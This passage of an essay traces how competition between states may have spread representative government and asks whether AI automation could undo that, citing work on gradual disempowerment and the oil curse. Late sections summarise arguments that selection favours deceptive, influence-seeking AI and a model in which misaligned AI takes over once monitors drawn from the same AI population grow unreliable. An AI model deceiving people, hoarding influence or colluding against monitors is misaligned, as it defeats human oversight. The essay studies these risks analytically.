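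A law that applied to all three companies would work best in this example, and would keep them under separate owners. It would need to cover only the dangerous capability and leave C free to catch up in everything else. Otherwise, it would protect the leaders, as *The American Conservative* warns. An expiry date and a right of appeal to the courts would make it harder for officials to use the law against companies they disliked. The law would work only if the regulator could recognise the dangerous capability in time and the law could reach C. If C were Chinese, binding all three companies would require an agreement between governments.

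The closest real case to an agreed slowdown so far is Anthropic's delay, which involved one company and no declared agreement. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, and Google kept releasing models during the delay. Anthropic can tolerate this for a few weeks, but it has less reason to accept a six-month delay unless its competitors also have to wait.

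## Competition between states and the rise of representative government

Unlike firms, states compete with no government above them to restrain them. According to the keeping-up argument, this competition forced rulers to share power. A king who feared his neighbours needed money, skilled people and soldiers, and he could get more of each by giving something in return. Historians have worked out separate mechanisms for money, for people who could leave, and for soldiers.

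### Money for war

Medieval kings lived largely off income from their own lands, which was too small to pay for cannon, fortresses and standing armies. To tax more, a king had to find out what people owned and make them pay. Merchants could hide coin or ship it abroad, which peasants could not do with their fields, so rulers who depended on merchants had to bargain with them. The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), described how rulers conceded courts, rights of petition and assemblies in return for revenue, so that representation emerged as a by-product of paying for armies.

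Douglass North and Barry Weingast wrote the best-known account of such a bargain, *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings of England had forced subjects to lend them money and often repaid it late, and in 1672 Charles II stopped payment on much of his debt. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and could hold the crown to its promises. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. By the 1730s it could borrow at about 3%, down from as much as 14% in the early 1690s.

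A king with limited powers can afford a bigger army than a king who answers to nobody, because he can borrow at a lower interest rate. Suppose lenders want an average return of 4%. If they think the king has an 8% chance of defaulting on everything within the year, they charge him 13%. If Parliament cuts that chance to 1%, they charge 5%. A treasury that can spend £1 million a year on interest can then borrow almost £20 million instead of less than £8 million.

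The economic historians Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that interest rates on English government debt stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, so lenders took a long time to trust the new arrangement. The arrangement was also a bargain among the rich. The political scientist Adam Przeworski summarises the usual story, in which growth began once property owners had enough political rights to protect their property from the monarch. But he also cites the economic historians Lindert and Williamson, who observed that only the top classes had a political voice in eighteenth-century Britain and that policy tended to favour them at the expense of the poor.

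In Prussia, similar pressure produced absolutism. The historian Otto Hintze argued in 1906 that a state with long land borders and strong neighbours needs a standing army, which its ruler can also use at home. England relied more on its navy, which could do little to force villagers to pay taxes. In 1653 the Elector Frederick William, who ruled Brandenburg and Prussia, bargained with his nobles. They granted him about half a million thalers over six years, and in return he confirmed their power over their peasants. He then used the army he had built to collect taxes without the assembly's consent. By 1740 his successors had about 80,000 soldiers and little more than two million subjects.

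Brian Downing, in *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), argued nearly the opposite of Tilly. Much of medieval Europe already had assemblies and self-governing towns before armies grew so large. Downing argued that these survived where a country could fight without taking too much from its own people, because it had the sea around it, rich trade, or allies and conquered lands that paid part of the cost. England, the Dutch Republic and Sweden kept their assemblies for such reasons. If he is right, England kept its Parliament partly because it faced less military pressure than Prussia, at least on land. Tilly's account allows for this. He classed Prussia and Russia as states built mainly by coercion, since their rulers had few merchants to bargain with.

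### Merchants and thinkers who could leave

Spain recaptured Antwerp in 1585, and the city lost about half its population within a few years. Many of its merchants took their money and contacts to Amsterdam. A century later, Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France, and perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 Protestants fled abroad, many of them skilled craftsmen. Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that European rulers learned restraint from such losses, because a state that robbed or persecuted useful people made its rivals richer.

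Joel Mokyr applied the argument to ideas in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). A thinker in trouble with one government could publish under another, and no ruler could suppress a book everywhere. But Mokyr thinks division alone would have left each country with a handful of isolated scholars, so Europe also needed a shared learned culture, in which people wrote to each other across borders and judged each other's work. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel traced Europe's political division back to the fall of the Roman Empire. Rome had ruled most of Europe's people, and nobody managed to rebuild its empire there, while in China one dynasty after another restored imperial rule.

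The threat to leave protects people only if they can carry it out and a rival state wants them. Louis XIV forbade ordinary Protestants to emigrate and sent men caught at the border to row in his galleys, and most Protestants stayed. Serfs in eastern Europe could not legally leave their lords' estates. Refugees were also willing to move to states without strong parliaments. Frederick William of Prussia had just weakened his own assemblies when he invited the French Protestants in, and about 20,000 came. They wanted toleration and secure property, which an absolute ruler can grant if it suits him.

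Scholars also moved between rival courts in China during the Warring States period, which ended in 221 BC. One of them, Shang Yang, left the state of Wei for Qin, where he registered the population, drafted it for war and farm work, and rewarded soldiers for the enemy heads they brought back. Qin eventually conquered all its rivals and founded a centralised empire. Shang Yang's move had thus helped to build a state that left scholars no rival court to go to. The political scientist Victoria Hui, who compared ancient China with early modern Europe, concluded that a balance among rival states need not last. If one state conquers the others, people lose any benefit they had from being able to leave for a rival.

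### Soldiers and votes

Before the 1790s, most European states fought mainly with paid professionals, many of them foreigners. Then revolutionary France conscripted its citizens, and its enemies needed larger armies to resist it. Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni modelled the political consequences in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008). In their model, conscripts fight badly if they gain nothing from winning. The ruling elite can promise them a share of the country's income after the war, but has no reason to pay once the war is over. Giving conscripts the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then set the taxes themselves.

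In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage showed that governments raised top tax rates most sharply when they fought wars with mass armies. People argued that if the state conscripted the sons of the poor, it should also conscript the wealth of those who stayed at home and profited. Extending the vote did much less to raise these taxes.

Britain seems to fit both accounts. In February 1918, during the First World War, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. But the Netherlands and Sweden, which stayed neutral, widened the vote at about the same time. Prussia had conscripted men since 1814, yet in 1914 it still weighted men's votes for its own parliament by how much tax they paid.

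In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Przeworski examined every country with representative institutions and found that the poorer classes mostly gained the vote by fighting for it. In another version of the abstract, he writes that both the statistics and politicians' statements at the time support the view that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Aidt and Jensen tested this explanation on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They reasoned that a revolution in a neighboring country makes rulers more afraid of one at home. They found robust evidence that this fear led to wider suffrage, and some evidence that war did too.

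An elite that fears its own people can give way even without a foreign enemy, so these results support what the keeping-up argument says about dependence on the people more than what it says about rivalry. War can still add to the fear, because it arms and organises the people and discredits rulers who lose. The Russian monarchy fell in this way in 1917, and the German monarchy in 1918.

Women mostly got the vote for another reason. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, found that 44% of the countries that enfranchised women did so gradually, after some men already had the vote. In these countries, politicians who faced competition backed the reform if they thought women would vote for their party. Competition between parties therefore helped extend the vote, whereas the keeping-up argument expects competition between states to do so. In another 28%, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's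 suffrage. This resulted from rivalry between states, but hardly from the kind of bargain Tilly described.

### Which states survive

Competition could have spread good institutions by destroying the states that lacked them, even if no ruler had ever bargained. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. If assemblies helped states borrow cheaply and attract talent, states with assemblies should have survived more often. Britain had far fewer people than France, but it borrowed more and won most of their wars between 1689 and 1815.

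Poland is a difficult case for this argument. Its nobles, perhaps 8% of the population, elected the king, and he could not tax them without their consent. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. In the eighteenth century Poland kept an army of around 20,000, while its neighbours had armies several times that size. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves between 1772 and 1795. Defenders of the selection argument blame the veto, with some reason, because a parliament that can't pass a tax can't fund a war. But strong neighbours can destroy a representative state because its government is about to become effective. Russia had worked to preserve the veto, and it invaded in 1792, the year after the Poles abolished it.

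In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, set out a more general selection argument to address whether anybody controls technological change. Historians who study a single invention closely usually find people making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both can be right. He explained in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that a community can live as it likes for a while, but it needs resources to keep going, so it has to survive economic competition and, eventually, an armed neighbour. If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Much of this happens without fighting, because rulers can anticipate defeat and change in time to avoid it.

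His main example is Japan. In the seventeenth century its rulers gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, though historians dispute how far Japan gave guns up. For two centuries Japan could keep to this choice because the sea protected it. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted him to stop a future bombardment. Within 15 years a revolution brought in a government determined to learn everything it could from the West.

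Japan's government also adopted a constitution, in 1889, but took much of it from Prussia, which had recently beaten Austria and France. Only about 1% of Japanese could vote in the first election. Dafoe's mechanism favours whatever makes a society stronger, which can include things its members would not have chosen. He mentions the spread of farming, which probably left the typical person less healthy for a very long time. The historian Thomas Hughes thought Britain's small local power stations suited British ideas of democracy, but Dafoe describes how a national grid replaced them once they became too expensive to keep.

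Statistical work supports the first step of Dafoe's argument. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that stronger competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because a backward country is easy to attack or coerce. But free societies may not be better at adopting new technology in heavy industry. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020), in *Regimes and Industrialization*, used 200 years of data on railway freight, energy use, iron and steel production, and manufacturing, and concluded that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may have a significant advantage.

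For much of the past two centuries, autocracies may have had an advantage in producing the things armies needed most. One proposed reason is that autocrats have more to fear from war, since they are more likely to lose their position if they are defeated. They can also seize land for a factory and more easily ignore the people they displace. Prussia, for example, built double-track railways to strategic points on its border, which allowed it to assemble an army corps three to seven times faster than France in the war of 1870.

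### What democracy adds to growth

If democracies grow faster, they should still outcompete other states in the long run. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) estimated democracy's effect on growth using data from 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They counted a country as democratic only when several indices agreed, which gave them 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back.

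Comparing a country before and after it becomes a democracy is misleading, because dictatorships tend to fall during economic slumps. If income drops by 5% and the dictator falls, a later recovery may look like a benefit of democracy. But if the slump has lasting effects, the new democracy may look worse than it is. Acemoglu and colleagues dealt with this problem in three ways.

- They took each country's own permanent characteristics and its recent income into account, and then compared it with countries that had not changed.
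- They modelled how likely a country was to become democratic, given its recent income, and reweighted the comparison accordingly. This did not require them to assume how income develops after the change.
- They used regional waves of democratisation to predict when a country would change. A wave that starts among its neighbours is less likely to be a result of the country's own economic prospects.

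By the first method, a country that became democratic and stayed so was about 20% richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. The second method gave an estimate of 20% to 25%, and the third about 25%. The effect did not depend on how rich the country was to begin with, but it was larger where more people had secondary schooling. Democracies seemed to gain by investing more, improving schools and health care, and having less unrest, though Acemoglu and colleagues are less sure of these explanations than of the overall effect.

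Eberhardt, in a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, showed that dropping a few well-chosen observations changes the results. When he allowed the effect to differ between countries and events in one country to affect others, he still found a robust gain, but only about half as large. In a 2025 review, the political scientist Maya Tudor counted 15 large global studies from the previous decade. Thirteen found that democracy clearly raised growth, and the other two found that it did so indirectly or under some conditions. This is good evidence that democracy helps growth on average, though a gain of 20% over 25 years is only about 0.7% a year.

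China's income per person grew by about 8% a year between 1978 and 2018, to more than 20 times its starting level. Tudor points out that autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies in every decade since the 1960s. She warns against envying China's success, because the party unity behind it had earlier driven the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, which killed enormous numbers of people.

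For someone choosing a form of government, average growth and the risk of disaster matter most, and both favour democracy. But competition between states can reward exceptional growth in a single state. Suppose ten democracies all grow by 2.5% a year, while nine of ten autocracies grow by 1% and the tenth by 8%. The autocracies average only 1.7%. After 40 years, each democracy's economy is 2.7 times its original size, but the tenth autocracy's is almost 22 times. If the most powerful state sets the terms for the rest, an autocracy can win even though autocracies grow more slowly on average. Such rapid growth rarely lasts, and Tudor notes that autocracies also have more large collapses, but the state's rivals have to deal with its power in the meantime.

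### Who else paid

According to Tilly, European great powers were at war with one another in more than 90% of the years in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Thirty Years' War alone killed perhaps a fifth of the population of the Holy Roman Empire, mostly through hunger and disease. Anyone who credits this rivalry with the rise of parliaments must also count these deaths against it, since most of the people who died never voted and had no say in the trade-off.

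Competition between European states harmed people outside Europe even more. Portugal turned Columbus down and Castile accepted him, which is often cited as an example of how rival courts gave new ideas a second chance. His voyages led to conquest, forced labour and epidemics that destroyed most of the Caribbean's population within a few generations. European and American traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto slave ships between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, and nearly two million of them died at sea.

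Representation could make these externalities worse. In 1698 the English Parliament opened the slave trade to independent merchants, who had campaigned against the Royal African Company's monopoly. English ships then carried many more captives. The merchants had used their rights as subjects to win freer competition, while the people they sold had neither rights nor a voice in Parliament. Representative government also gave opponents of slavery a way to win, and after a long public campaign Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, more than a century after opening it to independent merchants.

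### Waves that follow the winner

Democracy has spread in bursts and then retreated. *Why does Democratization Occur in Waves?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), dates the retreats to 1920–1935 and from 1945 to about 1970. States competed hard in both periods, and in the second the United States and the Soviet Union competed all over the world. This suggests that rivalry between states does not by itself favour democracy.

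Seva Gunitsky proposed another explanation in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014). He found that abrupt shifts in power among the leading states shaped the twentieth century's waves of democracy, fascism and communism. Each shift spread the form of government of whichever great power had just risen. The effect remained when he allowed for conditions within each country and for imitation between neighbouring countries.

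Gunitsky expanded the theory into a book, *Aftershocks* (2017), which Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues reviewed in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (2019). A rising power can force its system on others, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe in the late 1940s. It can also pay for change, and Gunitsky treats American aid to Western Europe under the Marshall Plan as the leading case. Or it can succeed and let others copy it, as many Europeans did after the First World War, when American democracy seemed to have proved itself. In the 1930s, Germany's economy recovered while the United States was still in the Depression, and fascism became the model to copy.

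One reviewer, Kyle Lascurettes, questioned whether power had really shifted in the 1930s, since Germany never overtook the United States, although he found the evidence of Nazi prestige compelling. Another, David Edelstein, asked whether shifts in power might also result from reform at home, since the Soviet Union's collapse had domestic as well as foreign causes. In a working paper, Gunitsky calls it a persistent puzzle that even the successful waves always end in partial or total rollback. Countries that adopt democracy in the excitement of a great victory often lack the institutions to keep it.

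Gunitsky's result weakens the claim that competition favours democracy, because the same process spreads dictatorship when a dictatorship wins. Germany lost the Second World War for many reasons unrelated to elections, including American oil and factories, and the Soviet dictatorship did most of the fighting against it on land. The half of Europe that the Soviet army occupied didn't become democratic, even though it had been on the winning side or been freed from Germany.

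A defender can answer that democracies win wars more often, so the waves should favour them in the end. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies had won about three-quarters of their wars since 1816, partly because elected leaders avoid wars they expect to lose. Michael Desch replied in *Power and Military Effectiveness* (2008) that they often won because they were richer or had stronger allies. The record covers few large wars, and the outcome of two of them accounts for much of today's democratic world, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

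Acemoglu and colleagues estimated democracy's effect on growth using regional waves of democratization, which had little to do with a country's own prospects. But if a dominant democracy rewards new democracies with trade and aid, some of the growth that follows may come from this patronage rather than from democracy itself. The researchers tried to separate the spread of democracy from the spread of economic conditions, but American power was strong throughout the period they studied, so nobody knows how much a new democracy would gain in a world led by China.

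### When free people make a state stronger

South Korea is probably the best modern case for the keeping-up argument. Its generals faced a hostile neighbour, so they built up heavy industry and expanded schooling. By 1987 the country had a large class of students and skilled workers, whom the generals needed but found hard to rule without their consent. Protests by these students and workers that year forced the government to allow a direct presidential election.

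North Korea has faced the same rivalry from the other side, and it also taught its people to read. But it sealed its borders and punished the families of people who fled, so its subjects could neither leave nor organise. Its rulers have stayed in power even though its economy fell far behind its rivals'. They were helped by an ally and later by nuclear weapons, which a state can use to deter stronger states without relying on many willing citizens.

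Rulers also want educated people because they need better workers and recruits. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763, when its king ruled without a parliament. Tudor reports that in three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most people had access to primary education before they democratized. Schooling led to democracy only where educated people could also refuse to cooperate, and where repressing them would have harmed the state more than sharing power.

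Competition between states therefore rewards democracy only while free, educated people make a state stronger than obedient ones would. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy raised growth more in countries with better-schooled populations, which suggests that this was often true between 1960 and 2010. It was not true in the Prussia of 1700, where power came from drilled peasants and taxes on land, and automation could make it untrue again.

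## What happens to democracy when states and firms need fewer people

According to the keeping-up argument, rulers who compete with other states share power because they need their people. AI could remove that need without ending the competition. If machines do most of the work and fighting, a ruler can match his neighbours by buying machines, and he may find that schools, pensions and free speech hurt his position more than they help it. Competition would then give him a reason to neglect the people he once had to bargain with.

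*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this reversal. It describes how humans could slowly lose influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Its argument about states and firms is roughly as follows.

1. People influence governments and firms on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a product. They also influence them because governments and firms need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
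2. Much of the good treatment that people receive depends on this need.
3. AI will take over more and more of what people do, because organisations that use it will outcompete those that don't.
4. People whom nobody needs also find it harder to exert influence on purpose. Nobody fears a strike by people without jobs.

If the premises hold, governments and firms will gradually stop serving people, although elections may continue. The second premise is the hardest to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, nobody has seen a society that could do without its people. The evidence has to come from states that needed their people somewhat less.

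Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits and giving people the money, makes people depend on the state just as the state stops needing them. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and fairly cooperative, whereas one that pays their living costs can threaten to stop paying. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simple scenario in which wages rise at first and collapse only when automation is well advanced, so people may get little warning.

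The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel reached a similar conclusion from history in his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two centuries, alongside industrialisation. If industrial conditions caused democracy to spread, automation could end those conditions. Garfinkel doesn't put much trust in any theory of why democracy spread. But even without a theory, he thinks a two-century trend is weak evidence that democracy will last, since democracy in ancient Greece died out after about that long. He concedes that some trends do last, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam.

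David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the argument more bluntly in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks people who lose their jobs will at first become more troublesome to governments, because they will have all day to protest and AI to help them organise. Governments tolerate road blockades today partly because most people have to go to work. If a third of the population could join in every day, a government might restrict protest to avoid collapse, and it would no longer need to let people move freely for the sake of the economy.

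In their 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine name the problem after the resource curse, the theory that rulers with oil or diamonds govern badly because they can get rich without a productive population. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace more senior staff with AI. Whoever controls the AI would then have little financial reason to invest in anyone else. They want to spread AI widely, so that it makes ordinary people more productive, and to strengthen democratic institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

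### The cost of keeping people on

Suppose two insurers each spend 50 million a year on staff who assess claims, and AI could do the same work for 10 million. An insurer that switches saves 40 million, which it can split between lower prices and higher profits. Its rival can keep its staff only as long as customers accept higher prices or shareholders accept lower profits. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to reach managers too, because a company whose people check every decision will be slower than one that lets AI decide.

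Competing states face a similar choice. Imagine two states with equal incomes that no longer need human labour. The first spends generously on its people and invests 20% of its income in machines. The second spends less on its people and invests 40%. If every four percentage points of investment add one point of growth, the first grows by 5% a year and the second by 10%, and after 20 years the second has an economy two and a half times as large. Today the generous state would get much of its money back, because healthy and educated people produce more. Acemoglu and colleagues thought that better schools and health care were part of why democracies grow faster. That advantage would disappear if people's work no longer mattered to the economy.

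Duvenaud doubts that voters could do much about this through elections. He expects politicians to promise to keep people in charge and then, whichever party wins, to find that they can't do so without their state falling behind. This assumes that falling behind would do the state serious harm. A state that can deter an attack, or that has a powerful protector, may be able to grow more slowly and keep people in charge.

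Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument from selection to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Developers build many versions, copy the features of the successful ones and drop the others. He argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that need little supervision, and systems that deceive people or gather influence when this helps them spread.

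People still do much of the selecting. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare the process to domestication, in which breeders keep the animals that suit them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how strict this selection would have to be. In the model, AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned systems, which care about people's welfare, leave some resources to people, while misaligned systems leave them nothing. Misaligned systems spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that aligned systems give up.

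Suppose aligned systems leave people 10% of their resources, and monitors take away 40% of a misaligned system's resources when they catch it. If they catch 20% of misaligned systems, the expected penalty is 8%, so misaligned systems spread. If they catch 30%, the penalty is 12%, so misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, some of them may be misaligned too, and the detection rate falls as misalignment spreads. In the 30% case, misaligned systems then take over once they make up more than about a sixth of the population. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how well people supervise AI, which competition gives them a reason to neglect.

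### Why elites concede the vote

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give the best-known account of why a ruling elite would give away power in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). The poor outnumber the elite, but they can threaten a revolution only in unusual times, such as during a slump or after a lost war. Like the conscripts in Ticchi and Vindigni's model, they can't rely on the elite to keep a promise of money once the threat has passed, so they demand the vote. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in the 1830s, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

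A simplified version with a strike instead of a revolution shows what automation would change. Suppose sharing power costs the elite 20 a year, and a general strike would halve all the output that depends on people's willing work. If that output is 60, the strike costs the elite 30, so it concedes. If machines then take over two-thirds of this work, only 20 of output still depends on willing workers, so a strike costs 10 and the elite refuses. Even if the machines produce 500 a year and the elite can easily afford to concede 20, it still refuses, because a strike would cost it only 10.

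Cheaper repression has the same effect. If the police could break the larger strike at a total cost of 15, the elite would rather pay that than concede 20. Kulveit and colleagues expect that automating the police and army will reduce the risk that security forces refuse to act, and that AI surveillance will let a government stop unrest before it grows.

Automation could also give elites more to lose by conceding democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industrialists feared democracy less than landowners did because voters can divide up an estate more easily than a car factory, and because the factory's owner benefits when taxes pay for schools. Garfinkel points out that automation would reverse much of this. People without wages would depend on redistribution and vote for more of it. Wealth would look less deserved if nobody worked for it, and taking it from the owners would disrupt production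 less.

In *Tearing at the Seams?*, the political scientist Moritz von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason democracy arose. He notes that countries with heavily armed citizens are not much more likely to be democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to overthrow Gaddafi. Von Knebel gives more weight to growing equality, the need for educated workers, and the wartime need for soldiers and taxes.

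Von Knebel's evidence on guns has little bearing on strikes, which stop production without weapons. Aidt and Jensen's finding that revolutions abroad led to wider suffrage at home also counts against his view. But this disagreement matters less for predicting the effects of AI, because rulers who no longer need soldiers or educated workers lose both the reasons to concede that von Knebel gives and those that Acemoglu and Robinson give. Equality, his remaining explanation, would also disappear if the income from AI went mainly to the people who own it.

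### Governments that live on oil

Oil brings in money without much help from the population. If the argument about need is right, governments that rely on oil revenue should be less democratic than those of similarly rich countries that don't.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that states that exported more oil were markedly more authoritarian, even after allowing for income and other differences. This was also true outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross proposed three explanations and found some support for each. Governments with oil money could keep taxes low and buy support, they could spend more on their security forces, and their people did not move into the education and jobs that help citizens to organise.

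However, oil states differ from other states in many ways, and some may have been undemocratic before they found oil. To account for this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with itself over time in a 2011 study, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in some tests countries became more democratic.

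Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in a 2014 reply and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy only since governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies pumped most of the oil in developing countries and kept much of the profit. After nationalisation, the money went to governments. This finding fits the theory well, because a ruler becomes independent of his people only when he gets the money himself. But if the theory applies only since the 1970s, fewer decades of evidence support it.

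Another way to avoid the problem is to look at when countries discovered oil, which depends partly on luck. Kevin Tsui estimated in 2011 that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, left a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after three decades than its earlier trend implied. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross reported that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic governments. Together, these studies make it fairly likely that oil money has helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s, but they don't show that it destroys existing democracies.

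Oil states are also an imperfect model of a fully automated state. Their rulers still need human soldiers, police and engineers, so complete automation could have a larger effect. On the other hand, several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs but little say in politics. Kulveit and colleagues call a similar outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer have much influence over what happens to them.

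### Landowners who bought tractors

Farming seems to show the opposite of the oil states. *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* (2020) argues that democracy became more likely when landowners needed fewer workers. A landowner who depends on many labourers wants to keep wages low and stop people from leaving, and a dictatorship will help him do both. Once he has tractors and harvesters, he no longer needs this help, so he has less reason to fight democracy.

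The switch to machines could be fast. Machines picked 42% of the cotton in the American South in 1960 and nearly all of it by the end of the decade. In Malaysia, machines harvested none of the rice in 1970 and over 80% of it in 1980.

The study compares the number of tractors per hectare with later democracy scores within each country, mostly between 1960 and 2000. A typical increase in tractors (one standard deviation) went with a rise of about 16 points on a 100-point democracy scale. The rise was about 40% smaller after allowing for income and for how many neighbouring countries were democratic. It was smaller still after allowing for worldwide trends, and was then no longer statistically significant on two other measures of democracy. The evidence is therefore suggestive, also because many other things changed in these countries and the study has no direct data on what landowners wanted.

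Even so, it exposes a weakness in the claim that people are safe as long as someone needs them. Planters and Prussian nobles used force on their slaves and serfs because they needed labour they did not want to pay for. Being needed protects workers only if they can refuse to cooperate, as South Korea's workers could in 1987.

Mechanisation often hurt rural workers. In Malaysia, landowners who had bought machines stopped providing a midday meal and a feast at the end of the harvest, and forced tenants off the land. Many displaced workers around the world moved to cities, where employers needed them and they could join unions. If AI could also do the work in cities, displaced workers would have nowhere to go for work. Mechanised farming shows that an elite can lose its reason to oppress people when it stops needing them, but others in these countries whose work still mattered could support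 democracy.

### Who owns the machines

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people don't have to work to be rich. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income they generate goes to the people who own the capital. If they do earn wages, developers can quickly make more AI systems until competition drives those wages down, and governments can tax what remains. Truthful AI advisers could also invest people's money and warn them when they were losing control.

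Davidson also doubts that competition would be fierce enough to ruin those at the top. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. They deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and none of them wants to lose control. He thinks a few people seizing extreme power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe, is about ten times more likely than all of humanity losing power to aligned AI. Because that loss would be gradual, he thinks much of the work on it could wait until people understand it better.

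Duvenaud replies that ownership may not last. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had all the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once owned nearly everything and ended up as figureheads. He worries that if the machine economy grows large enough to run short of land or energy, others will come to see human households as a waste of both. But the aristocrats are a fairly reassuring precedent, because many stayed rich for a century or more and the law generally protected their property while they lost power.

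Davidson's objection is less reassuring about democracy than it first appears. He agrees that states will lose a reason to care about citizens whose work has no value, and that wealth and power could become concentrated among a few owners, executives and officials. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether those few would lose power too. According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of all shares held by households. If income from capital replaced wages tomorrow, most people would receive very little of it unless the government redistributed it. The outcome for most people would therefore depend on whether they could still use their votes. Davidson's advice to wait is risky if their bargaining power is shrinking in the meantime.

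### Institutions that outlast their causes

Retired people show that voters can keep their influence after they stop working. Governments don't need pensioners' labour, but most rich democracies pay them generous pensions because they vote in large numbers. Pensioners also have the support of people who work and pay taxes, since these include their children and most workers expect to retire one day. If hardly anyone worked, voters would lack this support, and their votes alone might not be enough to keep their influence.

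Boix (2021) is fairly hopeful about rich democracies. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, he argues that people accept democracy when losing an election doesn't hurt them too much. Wealth and equality, which he stresses in his work on capitalism, help with this, and so does owners' ability to move their assets abroad when taxes become too high. Democracy's survival also depends on how hard it would be to deprive people of the vote. AI would probably make incomes less equal and repression easier, but it would also make countries richer.

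Boix adds that elections can correct the damage, because parties compete for the votes of people harmed by new technology. After the Second World War, democratic governments built welfare states that spread the gains from industry and made voters more willing to support markets. He is less hopeful about poorer countries with weak elections. These countries could lose factories to robots in rich countries and have less money to spend on people who lose their jobs.

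At the time of writing, Boix thought AI would most likely replace low-skilled and semi-skilled workers but still need highly skilled ones. A large educated class would then keep some bargaining power. He also considered full automation, in which owners receive all the income from production and everyone else depends on them or on the government. Elections would then have to settle a much larger conflict.

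Several countries with large oil or mineral incomes have stayed democratic. Norway was already a secure democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Botswana has relied largely on diamonds since soon after its independence in 1966, and its ruling party handed over power in 2024 after losing an election for the first time. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while it relied on oil, but its democracy broke down in the 2000s and 2010s under governments that used oil money to build support. Good institutions can evidently survive for a long time after a government stops relying on taxpayers, though all three governments still needed people to keep order and run the state.

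Once institutions begin to fail, they seldom recover in time. Von Knebel cites a 2021 study by Boese and colleagues in which only about a fifth of the democracies that had started to become more autocratic avoided a complete breakdown. He also thinks AI could help autocrats with a traditional weakness, which is that they often make poor decisions because they lack reliable information. Democratic governments can learn from a free press and open argument that a policy is failing. An autocrat with capable AI might learn more without allowing anyone to criticise him.

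### Whether competition among AI systems would help people

An AI that doesn't care about people will never give up more for their help than the help is worth. This limits what people could gain if AI companies, or AI systems that act on their own, competed for their cooperation. Mohseni uses a bargaining model to test whether such competition would lead to people being paid well. In the model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and AI learns over time to do without people.

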